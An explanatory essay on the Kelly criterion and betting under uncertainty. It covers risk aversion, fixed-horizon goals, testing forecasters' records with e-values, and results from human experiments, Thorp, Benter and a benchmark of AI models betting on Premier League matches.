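Economists often describe attitudes to risk with a single number, c, called constant relative risk aversion. In this model, a person is equally averse to risking a given fraction of their wealth, however rich they are. Their utility is w^(1−c)/(1−c) for wealth w, or the logarithm of w when c is 1. The square-root bettor has c = ½, the cautious bettor who disliked the Kelly stake has c = 2, and someone who cares only about average wealth has c = 0.

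With no take and the whole bankroll spread over the outcomes, wealth is multiplied by b(x)/r(x) when x happens, so this person maximises

Σ p(x) [b(x)/r(x)]^(1−c) / (1−c).

At the best shares, moving a little money from one outcome to another makes no difference, which means that p(x) b(x)^(−c) r(x)^(c−1) is the same for every outcome. Solving for b(x) gives

b(x) proportional to p(x)^(1/c) r(x)^(1−1/c).

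When c is 1, the shares don't depend on the odds, and this is proportional betting. As c increases, the shares move towards the implied probabilities, and betting in those proportions carries no risk. For the 60% tipster and c = 2, the shares are in the ratio √0.6 to √0.4, or 55.05% and 44.95%. The difference between them is a stake of 10.1%, almost exactly half the Kelly stake.

The number of bets remaining doesn't affect the stake. The bets are independent, so the average of w^(1−c) over a series is the product of the averages for each bet, and the best stake for one bet is also the best for every bet in the series. This is why Samuelson's investors don't move towards the Kelly stake as their horizon gets longer.

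*Optimal Betting* (2025) cites a theorem of Merton's that explains the near match with half Kelly. If a bettor of this kind can adjust the stake continuously while prices move in tiny steps, the bettor stakes 1/c times the Kelly amount. Bets with small edges come close to these conditions. The paper also cites Richard Bellman and Robert Kalaba, who found that no other reasonable utility function leads to a constant share.

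To say what a bet is worth to each of these people, information theorists use the Rényi divergence of order α,

D_α(p||r) = [1/(α − 1)] log₂ Σ p(x)^α r(x)^(1−α).

As α approaches 1, this becomes relative entropy. It is never negative, it is zero only when p and r are the same (for any α above zero), and it never decreases as α rises, because higher orders give more weight to outcomes that are much likelier under p than under r. Bleuler, Lapidoth and Pfister (2020), in *Conditional Rényi Divergences and Horse Betting*, proved that when there is no take, shares b are worth

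D_{1/c}(p||r) − D_c(g||b)

bits per bet, where g is the best set of shares for that c. The value is the guaranteed growth rate that the person would accept in exchange for the bet. With c = 1, this is the formula for a bettor with mistaken beliefs. With c = 2 and the 60% tipster, the first term is 0.0146 bits, and a person who uses the Kelly stake loses all of it through the second.

| Risk aversion c | Best stake | Growth rate (bits per bet) | Value of the bet to this person (bits per bet) |
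|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 38.5% | 0.002 | 0.057 |
| 1 (Kelly) | 20% | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| 2 | 10.1% | 0.022 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 5.1% | 0.013 | 0.007 |

When there is a take, Bleuler and colleagues found that people with different values of c back the same outcomes in different amounts. For example, suppose horses A, B and C have chances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and payouts of 2.5, 3 and 3.5. The Kelly bettor stakes 20% on A and 5% on B, while someone with c = 2 stakes 10.1% on A and 2.8% on B. Neither bets on C.

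They also give a single strategy for long series of independent races that needs neither the true chances nor c, yet comes close to the best growth rate by everyone's standard. Cover's universal portfolio shows how this can work by dividing the money among all possible fixed shares. At even money, the bettor has at least 1/(n + 1) of what the best fixed share would have produced, whatever the results. Over 10,000 bets, this lowers the growth rate by at most 0.0013 bits per bet, whatever the bettor's c. But the bettor can still end up with only a ten-thousandth of the money, so each person would prefer their own stake if they knew the chances.

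A cautious bettor might instead mark down large payouts before working out the Kelly stake, but this can increase the stake. In an example of Whitmeyer's, an asset halves or quadruples with equal chance, and the Kelly investor keeps five sixths of their money in it and the rest in cash. Replacing each return with its square root shrinks the large gain most, but the calculation then puts everything in the asset, because the square root also makes the possible loss look smaller. Whitmeyer proves that a markdown f makes the investor more cautious in every such choice only if f is increasing and concave (rising ever more slowly) and r/f(r) is convex, where r is the return.

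### A fixed number of bets

Someone with 100 bets to make may have a goal instead of a value for c. Arcos and colleagues start by observing that a series of bets is equivalent to one bet on the whole sequence of results. Three tips can be right or wrong in eight patterns, and at even money each pattern pays 8 times the stake. The Kelly bettor in effect stakes 21.6% of the bankroll on three right tips, 14.4% on each pattern with one mistake, 9.6% on each with two, and 6.4% on three mistakes. Three right tips return 8 × 0.216 = 1.728 times the bankroll, the same as 1.2³.

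Patterns with the same number of right tips are equally likely, so only the share of right tips matters. If the outcomes occur with frequencies λ over n bets, wealth is multiplied by

2^(n [D(λ||r) − D(λ||b)]).

This has the same form as the usual growth formula, with the observed frequencies λ in place of the true chances p, and it is exact for any number of bets. The best shares in hindsight are b = λ, which multiply wealth by 2^(n D(λ||r)). The chance that the frequencies will be close to some λ other than p is roughly 2^(−n D(λ||p)). Higher returns require frequencies further from r, and beyond the Kelly rate these are also further from p, so the bettor has to choose between a high return and a good chance of getting it.

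A bettor who always stakes the same share and wants to grow by at least R bits per bet should choose b so that D(b||r) = R. The bettor then meets the goal if the share of right tips is at least b, and any other choice of b would need more right tips. With several outcomes, the best shares are proportional to p(x)^η r(x)^(1−η), the same formula as for risk aversion, with η = 1/c. Arcos and colleagues' main text gives η as between 0 and 1, which covers only goals below the Kelly rate. A higher goal needs an η above 1, which appears in a proof in their appendix.

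The table applies this to 100 bets with the 60% tipster. The last column is for a bettor who can vary the stake from one bet to the next.

| Goal | η | Best fixed stake | Right tips needed | Chance of success | Chance at the Kelly stake | Chance with varying stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.58 | 11.8% | 56 | 82% | 76% | 98% |
| 10 times | 1.07 | 21.4% | 61 | 46% | 46% | 77% |
| 100 times | 1.53 | 30.1% | 66 | 13% | 9% | 37% |
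| 1,000 times | 1.90 | 36.7% | 69 | 4% | 0.5% | 14% |

The Kelly stake is nearly the best choice for reaching a tenfold gain, because it typically produces a gain close to that. It is about a ninth as likely as a stake of 36.7% to reach a thousandfold gain.

A bettor who varies the stake does much better because they can put money only on patterns of right and wrong tips that meet the goal. To double their money, they buy the half of all patterns, weighted by price, with the most right tips, and each of these returns exactly twice the bankroll. In practice, they adjust the stake after every result so that their wealth always equals twice the starting bankroll times the chance, at the bookmaker's odds, that the final pattern will be one they chose. They double their money if about 51 or more tips are right and lose everything otherwise. Statisticians solve the same problem when they choose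 between two hypotheses, and Arcos and colleagues use this connection.

Their formulas don't show the difference between fixed and varying stakes, because they ignore factors that grow or shrink more slowly than exponentially. These factors hardly affect the rates over many bets, but they matter a lot over 100. For 100 bets, the formula puts the chance of a thousandfold gain at 22%, but the actual chance is 4% with the best fixed stake and 14% with varying stakes.

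The bettor can also choose the fixed stake that maximizes the amount they will reach at least nine times in ten. Over 100 games, they can count on 54 right tips with that confidence, so the best shares are 54% and 46%, which is a stake of 8%. With exactly 54 right tips, this stake turns a dollar into $1.38, while the Kelly stake turns it into 66 cents. Over 1,000 games, they can count on 580 right tips, and the best stake rises to 16%. Over ten games, they can count on only four, so the best stake is zero. As the series gets longer, the best stake approaches the Kelly stake of 20%.

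Arcos and colleagues remark that expected utility also has trouble when bets are few, since averages mean most over many bets. This is a weak argument against Samuelson, because John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived expected utility from assumptions about how a consistent person chooses between gambles, and those assumptions apply to a gamble taken once.

### Trading growth for steadiness

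Many bettors have neither a goal nor a value of c, and only want smaller swings. They can stake slightly less than the Kelly amount and lose little growth, because the growth curve is flat at its peak. Staking 18% instead of 20% reduces growth by about 1% and the size of the swings by about 10%. Each further reduction of the same size lowers growth by more but shrinks the swings by the same amount.

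*Phase transitions in optimal strategies for betting* (2020) balances growth against fluctuations by maximizing α times the growth rate minus 1 − α times its standard deviation. At α = 1 the best strategy is Kelly's, and at α = 0 it is to take no risk. For an even contest at even money, the best stake is 2p − 1 − 2κ√(p(1 − p)), where κ = (1 − α)/α. With the 60% tipster, the stake is 9.1% when α is 0.9 and zero when α is 0.83 or less, even though following the tipster would make the bettor rich over enough games. The stake falls to zero because the formula uses the standard deviation for a single bet. Over n bets, the standard deviation of the average growth rate is smaller by a factor of √n, so a bettor who plans to make many bets should use a smaller κ.

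Other methods limit the losses directly. *Risk-Constrained Kelly Gambling* maximises growth while requiring that the wealth factor raised to the power −λ average at most 1. This guarantees that the chance of ever falling to a fraction α of the starting money is below α^λ. To keep the chance of ever losing half the bankroll under 10%, λ has to be 3.32, and the best stake with the 60% tipster is 9.3%. *Risk-Constrained Kelly for Mutually Exclusive Outcomes* (2026) shows that in a race with a take, the condition doesn't change which horses the bettor backs, only how much to stake on them.

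The 2012 paper that discusses Markowitz proposes a compromise between him and Samuelson. Each investor sets a floor as a share of their highest wealth so far, according to their taste for risk, and then maximises long-run growth without falling below it. If prices move continuously, the solution is to apply the Kelly stake only to the money above the floor. A bettor with a peak of $100 and a floor of $50 would stake 20% of $50, or $10. After a loss, the stake would be 20% of $40, or $8. Each new peak raises the floor. With a floor at half the peak, wealth grows about half as fast as at the full Kelly stake. Half Kelly keeps three quarters of the growth, but it has no floor, so a long enough losing streak can take away almost everything.

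## Judging from a record whether a bettor has information

Every method of choosing a stake assumes that the bettor knows something the odds don't reflect. Someone who is about to pay a tipster or trust their own model has to judge from past bets whether that is true. If the bettor reinvested at fair odds, the factor by which their wealth has grown measures the strength of the evidence that they know something the odds don't.

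### Wealth as evidence

At fair odds, a bettor without information neither gains nor loses on average, however they choose their stakes. The mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 that such a bettor has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding 20 times their starting money. The same holds for any other multiple, so the chance of ever reaching 100 times is at most 1 in 100. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a result about a gambler who hopes to win a casino's entire capital.

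Suppose the bettor starts with 1 and stops as soon as their wealth reaches 20. Stopping is the same as staking nothing from then on, so their wealth after n bets still averages 1. If c is the chance that they have reached 20 by then, the average is at least 20c, because wealth is never below zero. So c is at most 1/20 for every n. A take lowers the average below 1, which makes reaching 20 even less likely.

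The proof doesn't work for flat stakes on credit, because losses can then exceed the starting money. Someone who keeps staking $1 on coin tosses will eventually be $10 ahead with probability one. The chance that this happens within 1,000 tosses is 75%, and a bettor who stops once $10 ahead has a profitable record. Scientists can do the same by collecting data until a result looks significant. Ramdas and colleagues report that William Feller noticed this in research on extrasensory perception in 1940. They also cite a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data.

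The chance that a bettor who reached 20 was merely lucky can be much higher than the 1 in 20 limit. If one tipster in 100 has information, and all who have it eventually reach 20, up to about five of the other 99 can be expected to get there by luck. If five do, only about one in six of the tipsters who reached 20 has information.

### How many bets it takes

Multiplying wealth by 20 takes log₂ 20 = 4.32 doublings. With the 60% tipster, wealth at the Kelly stake grows by 0.029 doublings per game, so this takes about 150 games on average. With a 52% tipster it takes about 3,700.

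Waudby-Smith, Sandoval and Jordan (2025) prove in *Universal Log-Optimality for General Classes of e-processes and Sequential Hypothesis Tests* that, however a bettor varies the stakes, the average number of bets needed to reach the target is at least the logarithm of the target divided by the Kelly growth rate. At the Kelly stake, the percentage gap between the average and this minimum shrinks as the target rises.

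The limit applies even to tests that don't involve betting. *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (2025) derives it for any test that wrongly finds information at most 5% of the time and always finds real information eventually. Such a test finds information with probability 1 if the signal is real and at most 0.05 if it isn't, so the relative entropy of its verdict between the two cases is at least 4.32 bits. Reducing a record to a verdict can't increase relative entropy, so the record must provide at least 4.32 bits on average. Each game with the 60% tipster provides 0.029 bits.

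The table gives this minimum for other tipsters. In the last column, the bettor has to show that the tips are good enough to overcome the take.

| How often the tip is right | Average bets needed at even money | Average bets needed at a payout of 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 3,700 | no edge to find |
| 55% | 600 | 2,700 |
| 60% | 150 | 270 |
| 75% | 23 | 28 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 |

These figures assume that the person judging the record knew which accuracy to bet on. Someone who has to learn it as the games are played, using the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule, needs about 275 games instead of 150 for the 60% tipster.

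The Kelly stake isn't the best choice when the number of bets is fixed, as the previous section showed. In *Adaptive Clinical Trials Based on Design-Optimal E-Values with Automatic Curtailment*, Baas, ter Schure and van Rosmalen (2026) found that in small medical trials, bets designed for the planned number of patients work better than growth-optimal ones. In these trials, a sceptic of the old treatment's success rate bets that each new patient will respond. They also describe other researchers' work showing that a bettor should stake more than the Kelly amount when behind schedule and less when ahead.

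Over 100 games with the 60% tipster, a bettor can raise the chance of reaching 20 times the starting money from about 40% to 62% by varying the stakes to suit that goal. But a bettor who does this and falls short has no money left to continue the test with more games.

### Scoring forecasts without money

A forecaster who has published probabilities has a record that others can judge without any betting. With no take and the whole bankroll spread over the outcomes, wealth is multiplied by b(x)/r(x) when x happens, so

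log₂(final wealth / starting wealth) = Σ log₂ b(x) − Σ log₂ r(x),

where the sums run over the results that occurred. Each sum is a logarithmic score, which is the total of the logarithms of the probabilities that a forecaster gave to the actual results. The gain is therefore the bettor's score minus the bookmaker's, as MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, points out. Someone who follows the 60% tipster gains 0.263 bits on the bookmaker with each right tip and loses 0.322 with each wrong one. After 60 right tips in 100, the lead is 2.9 bits, or 7.5 times the starting wealth.

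*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) notes that the odds cancel when we compare two forecasters, just as they do when we compare two traders who bet at the same prices.

The logarithmic score depends only on the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, while the Brier score also depends on how the forecaster divided the remaining probability. In MacKay's example, one person gives Brazil a 55% chance of beating Ghana and a 45% chance of a draw. Another gives a 50% chance of a win, 30% of a draw and 20% of a loss. When Brazil wins, the logarithmic score ranks the first person higher and the Brier score ranks the second person higher.

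Win rates are a worse guide because they ignore the odds. *What a Bet Shows*, a blog post, argues that a single bet proves little but a long record is informative, and mentions that its author won 14 bets out of 14. At even money, a bettor without information would do this once in 16,384 attempts on average. If the odds had implied a 90% chance of winning each bet, such a bettor would do it 23% of the time.

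Flat-stake profits can depend on a single lucky win. Suppose someone bets $1 on each of 41 outsiders at a payout of 50 and wins once. They are $9 ahead, a return of 22%. At fair odds, a bettor without information would do at least as well 56% of the time.

Contests can distort records too. MacKay led a World Cup prediction tournament in his university department with a few matches left, so he switched to more cautious probabilities to protect his lead. Players who are behind have an incentive to exaggerate their forecasts and hope to get lucky. MacKay suggests collecting all forecasts in advance and not giving the whole prize to the winner.

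### Testing by betting

In *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication*, Shafer (2019) proposes using bets to test scientific hypotheses in general. A hypothesis gives probabilities for the outcome of an experiment, and these set a fair price for any bet on that outcome. A sceptic chooses a bet that can't lose more than its price and announces it before the result is known. The betting score is the bet's payoff divided by its price. Shafer suggests that a score of 5 may deserve attention and that 100 or 1,000 might be conclusive.

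Statisticians call a measure of evidence an e-value if it is never negative and averages at most 1 when the hypothesis is true. Every betting score is an e-value. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) traces testing with e-values to Ville, Kelly, Cover and the statisticians Abraham Wald and Herbert Robbins.

Every bet implies an alternative hypothesis. If a bet returns S(y) for each dollar when the result is y, and p(y) is the hypothesised probability, then the products q(y) = S(y) p(y) add up to one. They are therefore probabilities themselves, and

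S(y) = q(y) / p(y).

The score is how many times more likely the result is under q than under p. If the sceptic believes q, this bet also maximizes the expected logarithm of the score, so it is the Kelly bet. Shafer prefers it because scores from successive experiments multiply, as wealth does over successive bets.

Suppose a tipster claims to be right 75% of the time and gets 59 games out of 100 right. A coin would do at least this well only 4.4% of the time, so by a standard test at the 5% level the tipster has information. But a Kelly bettor who believed the claim would stake half the bankroll on every tip at even odds and end with 1.5⁵⁹ × 0.5⁴¹ = 0.011 times the starting money. The record is about 90 times more likely from a coin than from a tipster who is right 75% of the time. Shafer gives a similar example, in which the sceptic loses more than half the money on a result that is significant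 at the 5% level.

A low score doesn't show that the odds are right, because a different bet might have made money. If the same tipster had claimed 60%, the score would have been 1.2⁵⁹ × 0.8⁴¹ = 5.0, which is above 1 but well short of 20. The sceptic could also have known in advance that 100 games would be too few, because if the 60% claim is true, the typical score after 100 games is 7.5. Shafer calls this typical score the implied target.

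A p-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the hypothesis is true. Its inverse, 1/p, can't serve as a betting score, because only someone who knew the result beforehand could have made the bet that earns it. Shafer suggests the simple conversion 1/√p − 1, though he regards the choice as arbitrary. It turns a p-value of 0.05 into a score of 3.5, and 0.01 into 9.

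Ramdas and colleagues explain how to combine scores. If a second bet follows the first and is fair given the earlier results, the scores multiply. If two people bet on the same games, their scores can be averaged, with weights chosen in advance. A bettor can't multiply past peaks. Someone who reached 20, fell back to 2 and then multiplied their money by 5 has a score of 10, not 100. Ville's inequality covers the claim to have reached 20 at some point, but *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023) warns against using it to carry evidence from the peak into later experiments.

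### Betting against a family of hypotheses

Sometimes the hypothesis is a range of probabilities. To show that a tipster can beat a payout of 1.9, a sceptic has to refute every accuracy up to 52.6%, so the betting score must average at most 1 under each of them. In this example, wealth can grow at the relative entropy between the tipster's true accuracy and the nearest accuracy in the range. For a tipster who is right 60% of the time, the nearest is 52.6% and the relative entropy is 0.016 bits, which is also the Kelly growth rate at that payout.

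Ram and Ramdas (2026), in *The optimal betting wealth growth rate*, show that the guess can be too high and give the correct limit for any family, when the results are independent draws from one distribution. Let Qⁿ be the true distribution of n results. Now take every distribution R under which all the valid bets on n results average at most 1. These include the members of the family, mixtures of them and sometimes others. The fastest possible growth rate is

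lim (1/n) min D(Qⁿ||R) as n → ∞,

where the minimum is over all such R. Adding distributions can only bring the nearest one closer, so this rate never exceeds the relative entropy to the nearest member. The bettor can get as close to it as they like by choosing a long enough block of results, finding a nearly optimal bet on the whole block, and repeating that bet.

Suppose someone claims that a coin lands heads either 25% or 75% of the time, when it is really fair. The relative entropy of the fair coin to either version is 0.208 bits per toss. But a fair coin is an equal mixture of the two versions, so a bet on one toss that returns no more than its stake on average under both versions also returns no more than its stake on average for the fair coin. The bettor can't gain by making such bets one toss at a time. Two tosses differ 3/8 of the time under either version of the claim, but half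 the time if the coin is fair. Betting on pairs therefore gains 0.023 bits per toss, and the rate approaches 0.208 as the blocks get longer.

In another of Ram and Ramdas's examples, the shortfall is permanent. The example can be restated with a spinner that stops at a random point between 0 and 1. Someone claims that the spinner almost never stops in a short stretch next to 0, but doesn't say whether that stretch is the first half, the first quarter, the first eighth or something shorter still. In fact, every point is equally likely. Each version of the claim is at least 0.99 bits from the truth, because the spinner stops in a shorter stretch less often, but each stop there is much more surprising if the claim is true.

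Yet no bet against the whole claim can make money in the long run. Wherever the spinner stops, some version of the claim with a shorter stretch allows that result. As the stretch gets shorter, these versions approach the truth, so a bet that averages at most 1 under all of them also averages at most 1 under the truth.

Ram and Ramdas prove that the simple guess is right if the family is compact, which roughly means that it contains its own limits and doesn't spread out without end. The family of accuracies up to 52.6% is compact, so the simple guess is right for most claims about tipsters. *Power one sequential tests exist for weakly compact P against P^c* (2026) also treats the new rate as the correct target.

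### How records mislead

Ville's inequality applies to one bettor whom the judge chose before seeing any results. Among 50 independent tipsters without information, the chance that at least one multiplies their starting money by 20 can be as high as 92%. A judge who picks the best of the 50 afterward can correct for this by imagining the starting money divided equally among them. The best tipster's wealth then counts for a fiftieth as much, so it must grow 1,000-fold to be as convincing as a 20-fold gain by a single tipster chosen in advance. A tipster who is right 60% of the time needs about 340 games to do this, compared with about 150 for a 20-fold gain.

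Shafer describes a scientist who tests 20 factors at the 5% level, staking a dollar each time, and succeeds only on the last. The $20 payoff equals the $20 staked, so the score is 1. Shafer adds that this score could be unfair if the earlier experiments were promising, because the product of 20 scores slightly above 1 can be large. The count of attempts has to include unpublished ones, such as models a developer tried on the same past matches and dropped.

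Choosing the stake after seeing the results causes a similar error. Suppose a bettor without information makes 100 even-money bets, and someone then finds the fixed fraction of wealth that would have earned the most, whether bet on or against the tips. On average, that fraction would have produced about 13 times the starting money, although the bettor's actual wealth averages only the starting amount.

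Stale odds can make public information look private. Suppose news of an injury raises a team's chance of winning from 50% to 56%, and the bookmaker cuts the payout on a $1 bet from $2 to $1.79. If the record still uses the $2 payout, anyone who bet on the news will appear to have a growth rate of 0.010 bits per game. After about 415 such games, their recorded wealth will have grown 20-fold. This is good evidence that the old odds were wrong, but it doesn't show that the bettor knew anything the new odds left out.

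Back-tests, which apply a method to past events, can leak results into the signal. In the earlier example of the vet who examines two horses after each race, the reports add 0.105 bits per race when the bettor uses them for the next race. If a database files each report under the date of the race it followed, a back-test will treat the report as available before that race and show a gain of 0.463 bits. Even a leak of one result in 25 raises the accuracy of a method that otherwise guesses from 50% to 52%. Betting on future events avoids this problem, provided the bettor announces each stake before the result, as Shafer's method requires.

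A record can also use odds that nobody could have bet at. At a racetrack, the final payout is unknown until betting closes, and the bettor's own money lowers it. In the $1,000 win pool with $400 on one horse, the payout after the 16% take is 2.10, which gives a 5% edge if the horse has an even chance of winning. A bettor who adds $100 lowers the payout to 1.85 and loses 8% on average. The same problem arises when a record uses the best odds from several bookmakers, some of whom would have accepted only a few dollars.

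## How people, professionals and AI models have done in practice

Most betting records leave it unclear why the bettor won or lost, because nobody knows the true chances. Haghani and Dewey (2016) avoided this problem in *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* by telling people the chances. Their 61 subjects, mostly students of economics and finance or young professionals at finance firms, had half an hour to bet on a simulated coin. The instructions stated in bold that it would come up heads 60% of the time. Each subject started with $25 and could bet any amount on heads or tails at even money. They kept whatever they had at the end, up to a $250 limit that the program revealed only when they placed a bet that could reach it.

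### A coin with known odds

The coin lands heads as often as the 60% tipster is right, so the Kelly stake is 20% of the bankroll on heads. The first bet is $5 of the starting $25, and the next is $6 after a win or $4 after a loss. In Haghani and Dewey's simulations, a player who always staked the same share of the bankroll, anywhere from 10% to 20%, reached the maximum payout about 95% of the time. Only 21% of the subjects reached it. A third finished with less than they started with, including the 28% who went broke. The subjects' average payout was $91, compared with just under $240 in the simulations.

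Part of the difference comes from the number of flips. The 95% figure applies to a player who uses the whole half hour, enough time for about 300 flips. The subjects made 7,253 flips, an average of 119 each, and those who went broke had to stop early. Someone who stakes 20% and stops after 119 flips reaches the maximum about 65% of the time. That is still three times the subjects' rate, and this player has about a 1% chance of going broke, which Haghani and Dewey defined as finishing with less than $2.

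The subjects staked 15% of their money on average, which is sensible in a game with a cap, but their stakes varied widely. Someone who stakes 5% on three flips and 45% on the fourth also averages 15%, but their money grows at 0.004 bits per flip, compared with 0.027 for a constant 15%. Eighteen subjects bet everything on a single flip, which has a 40% chance of ending the game if they bet on heads and 60% if they bet on tails. Some subjects thought it best to raise their bets after losing, and others bet the same small amount every time.

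Two thirds of the subjects bet on tails at least once, and 29 did so more than five times. A 20% stake on tails loses 0.088 bits on average, about as much as three 20% stakes on heads gain. The 13 subjects who chose tails most often tended to do it after a run of heads, as if tails were due. Of those who answered a later question about the coin, 75% believed it was biased. Only five of the 61 subjects had heard of the Kelly criterion, and two of those five did badly.

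The experiment is a weak test of the exact Kelly stake. A player who can win at most $250 should bet less as the cap gets close, and $25 is such a small part of most people's wealth that a subject could reasonably bet more than the Kelly stake. In the simulations, even a player who staked 40%, which loses money in the long run, reached the maximum about 70% of the time, because the game ended as soon as the player hit the cap. The subjects followed no consistent rule, although they knew the probability and had nothing else to work out.

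### Thorp at the tables

Professional gamblers have to find the probabilities too. In blackjack, the dealer doesn't return used cards to the deck after each hand, so the cards already played change the chances on the next one. Thorp worked out how to use this information. Shannon told him about Kelly's paper in 1960, and Thorp used its rule to size his bets in casinos.

A card counter often knows that the next hand is a bad bet but may have to bet on it anyway to keep playing. Thorp calls these "waiting bets" and shows their effect with a simplified game. Half the hands have a 51% chance of winning and half have a 49% chance, and the player knows which kind is coming. If the player could skip the bad hands, the best stake on the good ones would be 2% of the bankroll. If the player must bet a third as much on the bad hands as on the good ones, the best stake on the good ones falls to 1.2%.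 The bankroll's growth rate falls by 60%, so doubling the money takes about 17,000 hands instead of 7,000.

In 1993 a young computer scientist showed Thorp a system for betting on sports, and Thorp put up $50,000 to test it. Over 101 days of betting in Nevada in early 1994, the system made $123,000 on about $2 million of bets, compared with a predicted profit of about $89,000. Thorp thought luck explained at most part of the difference, because he had deliberately kept the estimates low, knowing that overbetting does more harm than underbetting.

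The growth in wealth alone is only moderate evidence of an edge. The bankroll grew to about 3.5 times its starting size, and a bettor without information has up to a 29% chance of ever reaching that level at fair odds. The bookmakers' take lowers that chance. The test also followed a method fixed in advance, which avoids many of the errors that can affect back-tests.

Thorp placed between five and fifteen bets a day, so he had to decide how much to stake on several games at once. For two independent even-money bets with the same chance p of winning, the best stake on each is m/(1 + m²), where m = 2p − 1. At 60%, this is 19.2% of the bankroll on each game instead of 20%. The best stakes are much smaller when the bets tend to win and lose together. If the two 60% bets always have the same result, the best stake on each is 10%, because together they are one bet. Two blackjack hands at the same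 table are only partly correlated, so the reduction is between these two cases. With a 2% advantage and the usual estimate of their correlation, 0.5, the best stake on each is about 1.3%.

The system kept working, but Thorp stopped using it because carrying large amounts of cash and winning tickets between casinos was dangerous, and his other businesses were a better use of the time and money.

### Benter and the Hong Kong pools

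Benter built his signal from data on horses' past races. His program used a logit model, which turns a weighted sum of facts about each horse into its chance of winning, with the chances in a race adding up to one. Benter and his partner Alan Woods lost money at first, and were down $120,000 by the summer of 1986, the end of their first season in Hong Kong.

A model of this kind misses things that some bettors know, such as how fit a horse looks before the race. The public odds reflect some of that knowledge, so Benter combined the two. If the model gives horse i a chance fᵢ and the odds imply πᵢ, the combined chance is proportional to

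fᵢ^α × πᵢ^β,

where the weights α and β are the ones that best fit the results of past races. If α comes out close to zero, the model contains nothing that the odds don't already reflect, and there is no reason to bet.

The weights don't have to add up to one, which makes this more flexible than averaging. In the earlier coin example, a 70% signal and odds based on an 80% signal agree. Giving each a weight of one produces the correct 90.3%, which no average of the two could reach. But if the model and the public use much the same information, weights of one would count it twice. Only past results can show which case applies.

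Benter then staked a fraction of the Kelly amount, because his estimates were uncertain. Grady and colleagues add that he also limited his bets because of their effect on the odds. Suppose a pool like the one in the previous section holds $100,000, with $40,000 on a horse that has an even chance of winning and a take of 16%. The edge is 5% at first, but if the bettor adds x dollars, the payout falls to

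0.84 × (100,000 + x) / (40,000 + x).

The edge disappears once the bet, x, reaches about $3,450. The largest possible expected profit is $41, from a bet of about $1,690. A bettor with $1 million who used the ordinary Kelly formula would stake about $45,000, drive the payout down to 1.43 and lose 28% of the stake on average.

This race can't yield more than $41 on average, however rich the bettor becomes. Once wealth is large compared with the pools, profits add up instead of compounding, and the bettor is much like Kelly's gambler who may bet only a dollar a week. Hong Kong suited Benter because its pools were very large. He reported significant profits over five years of actual betting.

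Benter and Thorp are well known because they succeeded. Nobody has counted the people who built similar systems and lost, so these two cases show that the method can work, but not how often it does.

### AI models in the Premier League

KellyBench, by Grady and colleagues at General Reasoning, tests AI models on forecasting football matches, finding bets with an edge and choosing stakes over the 120 matchdays of the 2023–24 Premier League season. Each model starts with £220 and works in a computing environment without internet access. The data include match results back to 1993, bookmakers' odds back to 2002 and players' statistics back to 2008, and new results arrive after each matchday. The models can bet on a home win, a draw or an away win, and on whether a match will have over or under 2.5 goals.

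Grady and colleagues ran five AI models five times each. They compared the results with those of two people, who each had a week to build a forecasting model, and with those of a standard statistical method that Mark Dixon and Stuart Coles published in 1997.

| Bettor | Average return | Worst and best run | Average number of bets | Forecasts behind the market (bits per bet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
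| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | −7.9% | −32.9% to +34.1% | 115 | 0.023 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | −11.2% | −44.7% to +21.5% | 202 | 0.023 |
| GLM-5 (Z.ai) | −51.6% | −100% to −14.3% | 221 | 0.078 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | −66.0% | −100% to +33.7% | 360 | 0.098 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | −89.6% | −100% to −77.7% | 178 | 0.115 |
| Person with two years' experience of football models | +5.1% | one run | 39 | not given |
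| AI researcher new to betting | −4.3% | one run | 140 | not given |
| Dixon–Coles method | −15.4% | one run | 249 | not given |

All five models lost money on average. Three of the 25 runs made a profit, and six lost the whole bankroll.

The models' forecasts were worse than the bookmakers'. The last column gives the difference between their logarithmic scores on the bets the models placed. If the odds included no bookmakers' margin, a bettor who spread the whole bankroll according to the models' forecasts would lose money at that rate. The best two models trailed the market by 0.023 bits per bet, almost as much as the 60% tipster is ahead of even odds. The bookmakers' margin of about 5.3% came on top of this. As in Metel's horse races, the outcomes a bettor overrates also tend to look like the best bets.

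In the first match of the season, for example, newly promoted Burnley played the champions, Manchester City. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6's forecasting program gave Burnley a 40.1% chance of winning, while the payout of 8 implied about 12%. By its own estimate, the bet had an edge of 220%. The program staked a quarter of the Kelly amount, £17, and added smaller bets on a draw and on a low score. All three bets lost, which cost 13% of the bankroll. Full Kelly would have staked 32% of the bankroll on Burnley alone, so the smaller fraction limited the damage from a bad forecast.

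Promoted teams caused problems in 22 of the 25 runs because the models had little relevant data on them. Luton had last played in England's top division in 1992, so the league data had no Luton matches. One run of GLM-5 identified the problem on the first day and stopped betting on Luton's matches, but kept betting on the other two promoted teams' matches. The models also misjudged draws and outsiders in 22 runs. That season had 82 draws, compared with a historical average of 97, and one GLM-5 run assumed a 25% chance of a draw in every match. It correctly identified this assumption as the cause of its losses in three documents, but never changed it.

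Most models discussed the Kelly criterion before they bet, but many didn't use it. In seven runs, the model wrote code for the Kelly stake but never used it. In nine, it had no systematic rule for its stakes. In one run, Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct function for a quarter of the Kelly stake, then got stuck sending faulty commands. One of those commands bet £251, or 98% of the remaining money, on a match between Burnley and Luton. In another run, Gemini 3.1 Pro bet 38% of its bankroll across 13 bets on the second matchday.

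Staking rules helped when the models followed them. Claude Opus 4.6 usually staked between 15% and 25% of the Kelly amount and never went broke. In its best run, a back-test showed a return of 9,858% because results had leaked into the forecasts. A large stake based on that figure could have been disastrous, but the model staked a quarter of the Kelly amount, with a limit of 8% of its bankroll, and finished 21.5% ahead.

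GPT-5.4's best run started with £220 and finished with £295. One bet of £8.64, on Aston Villa to beat Arsenal, paid ten times the stake. Without that win, the run would have ended slightly below £220.

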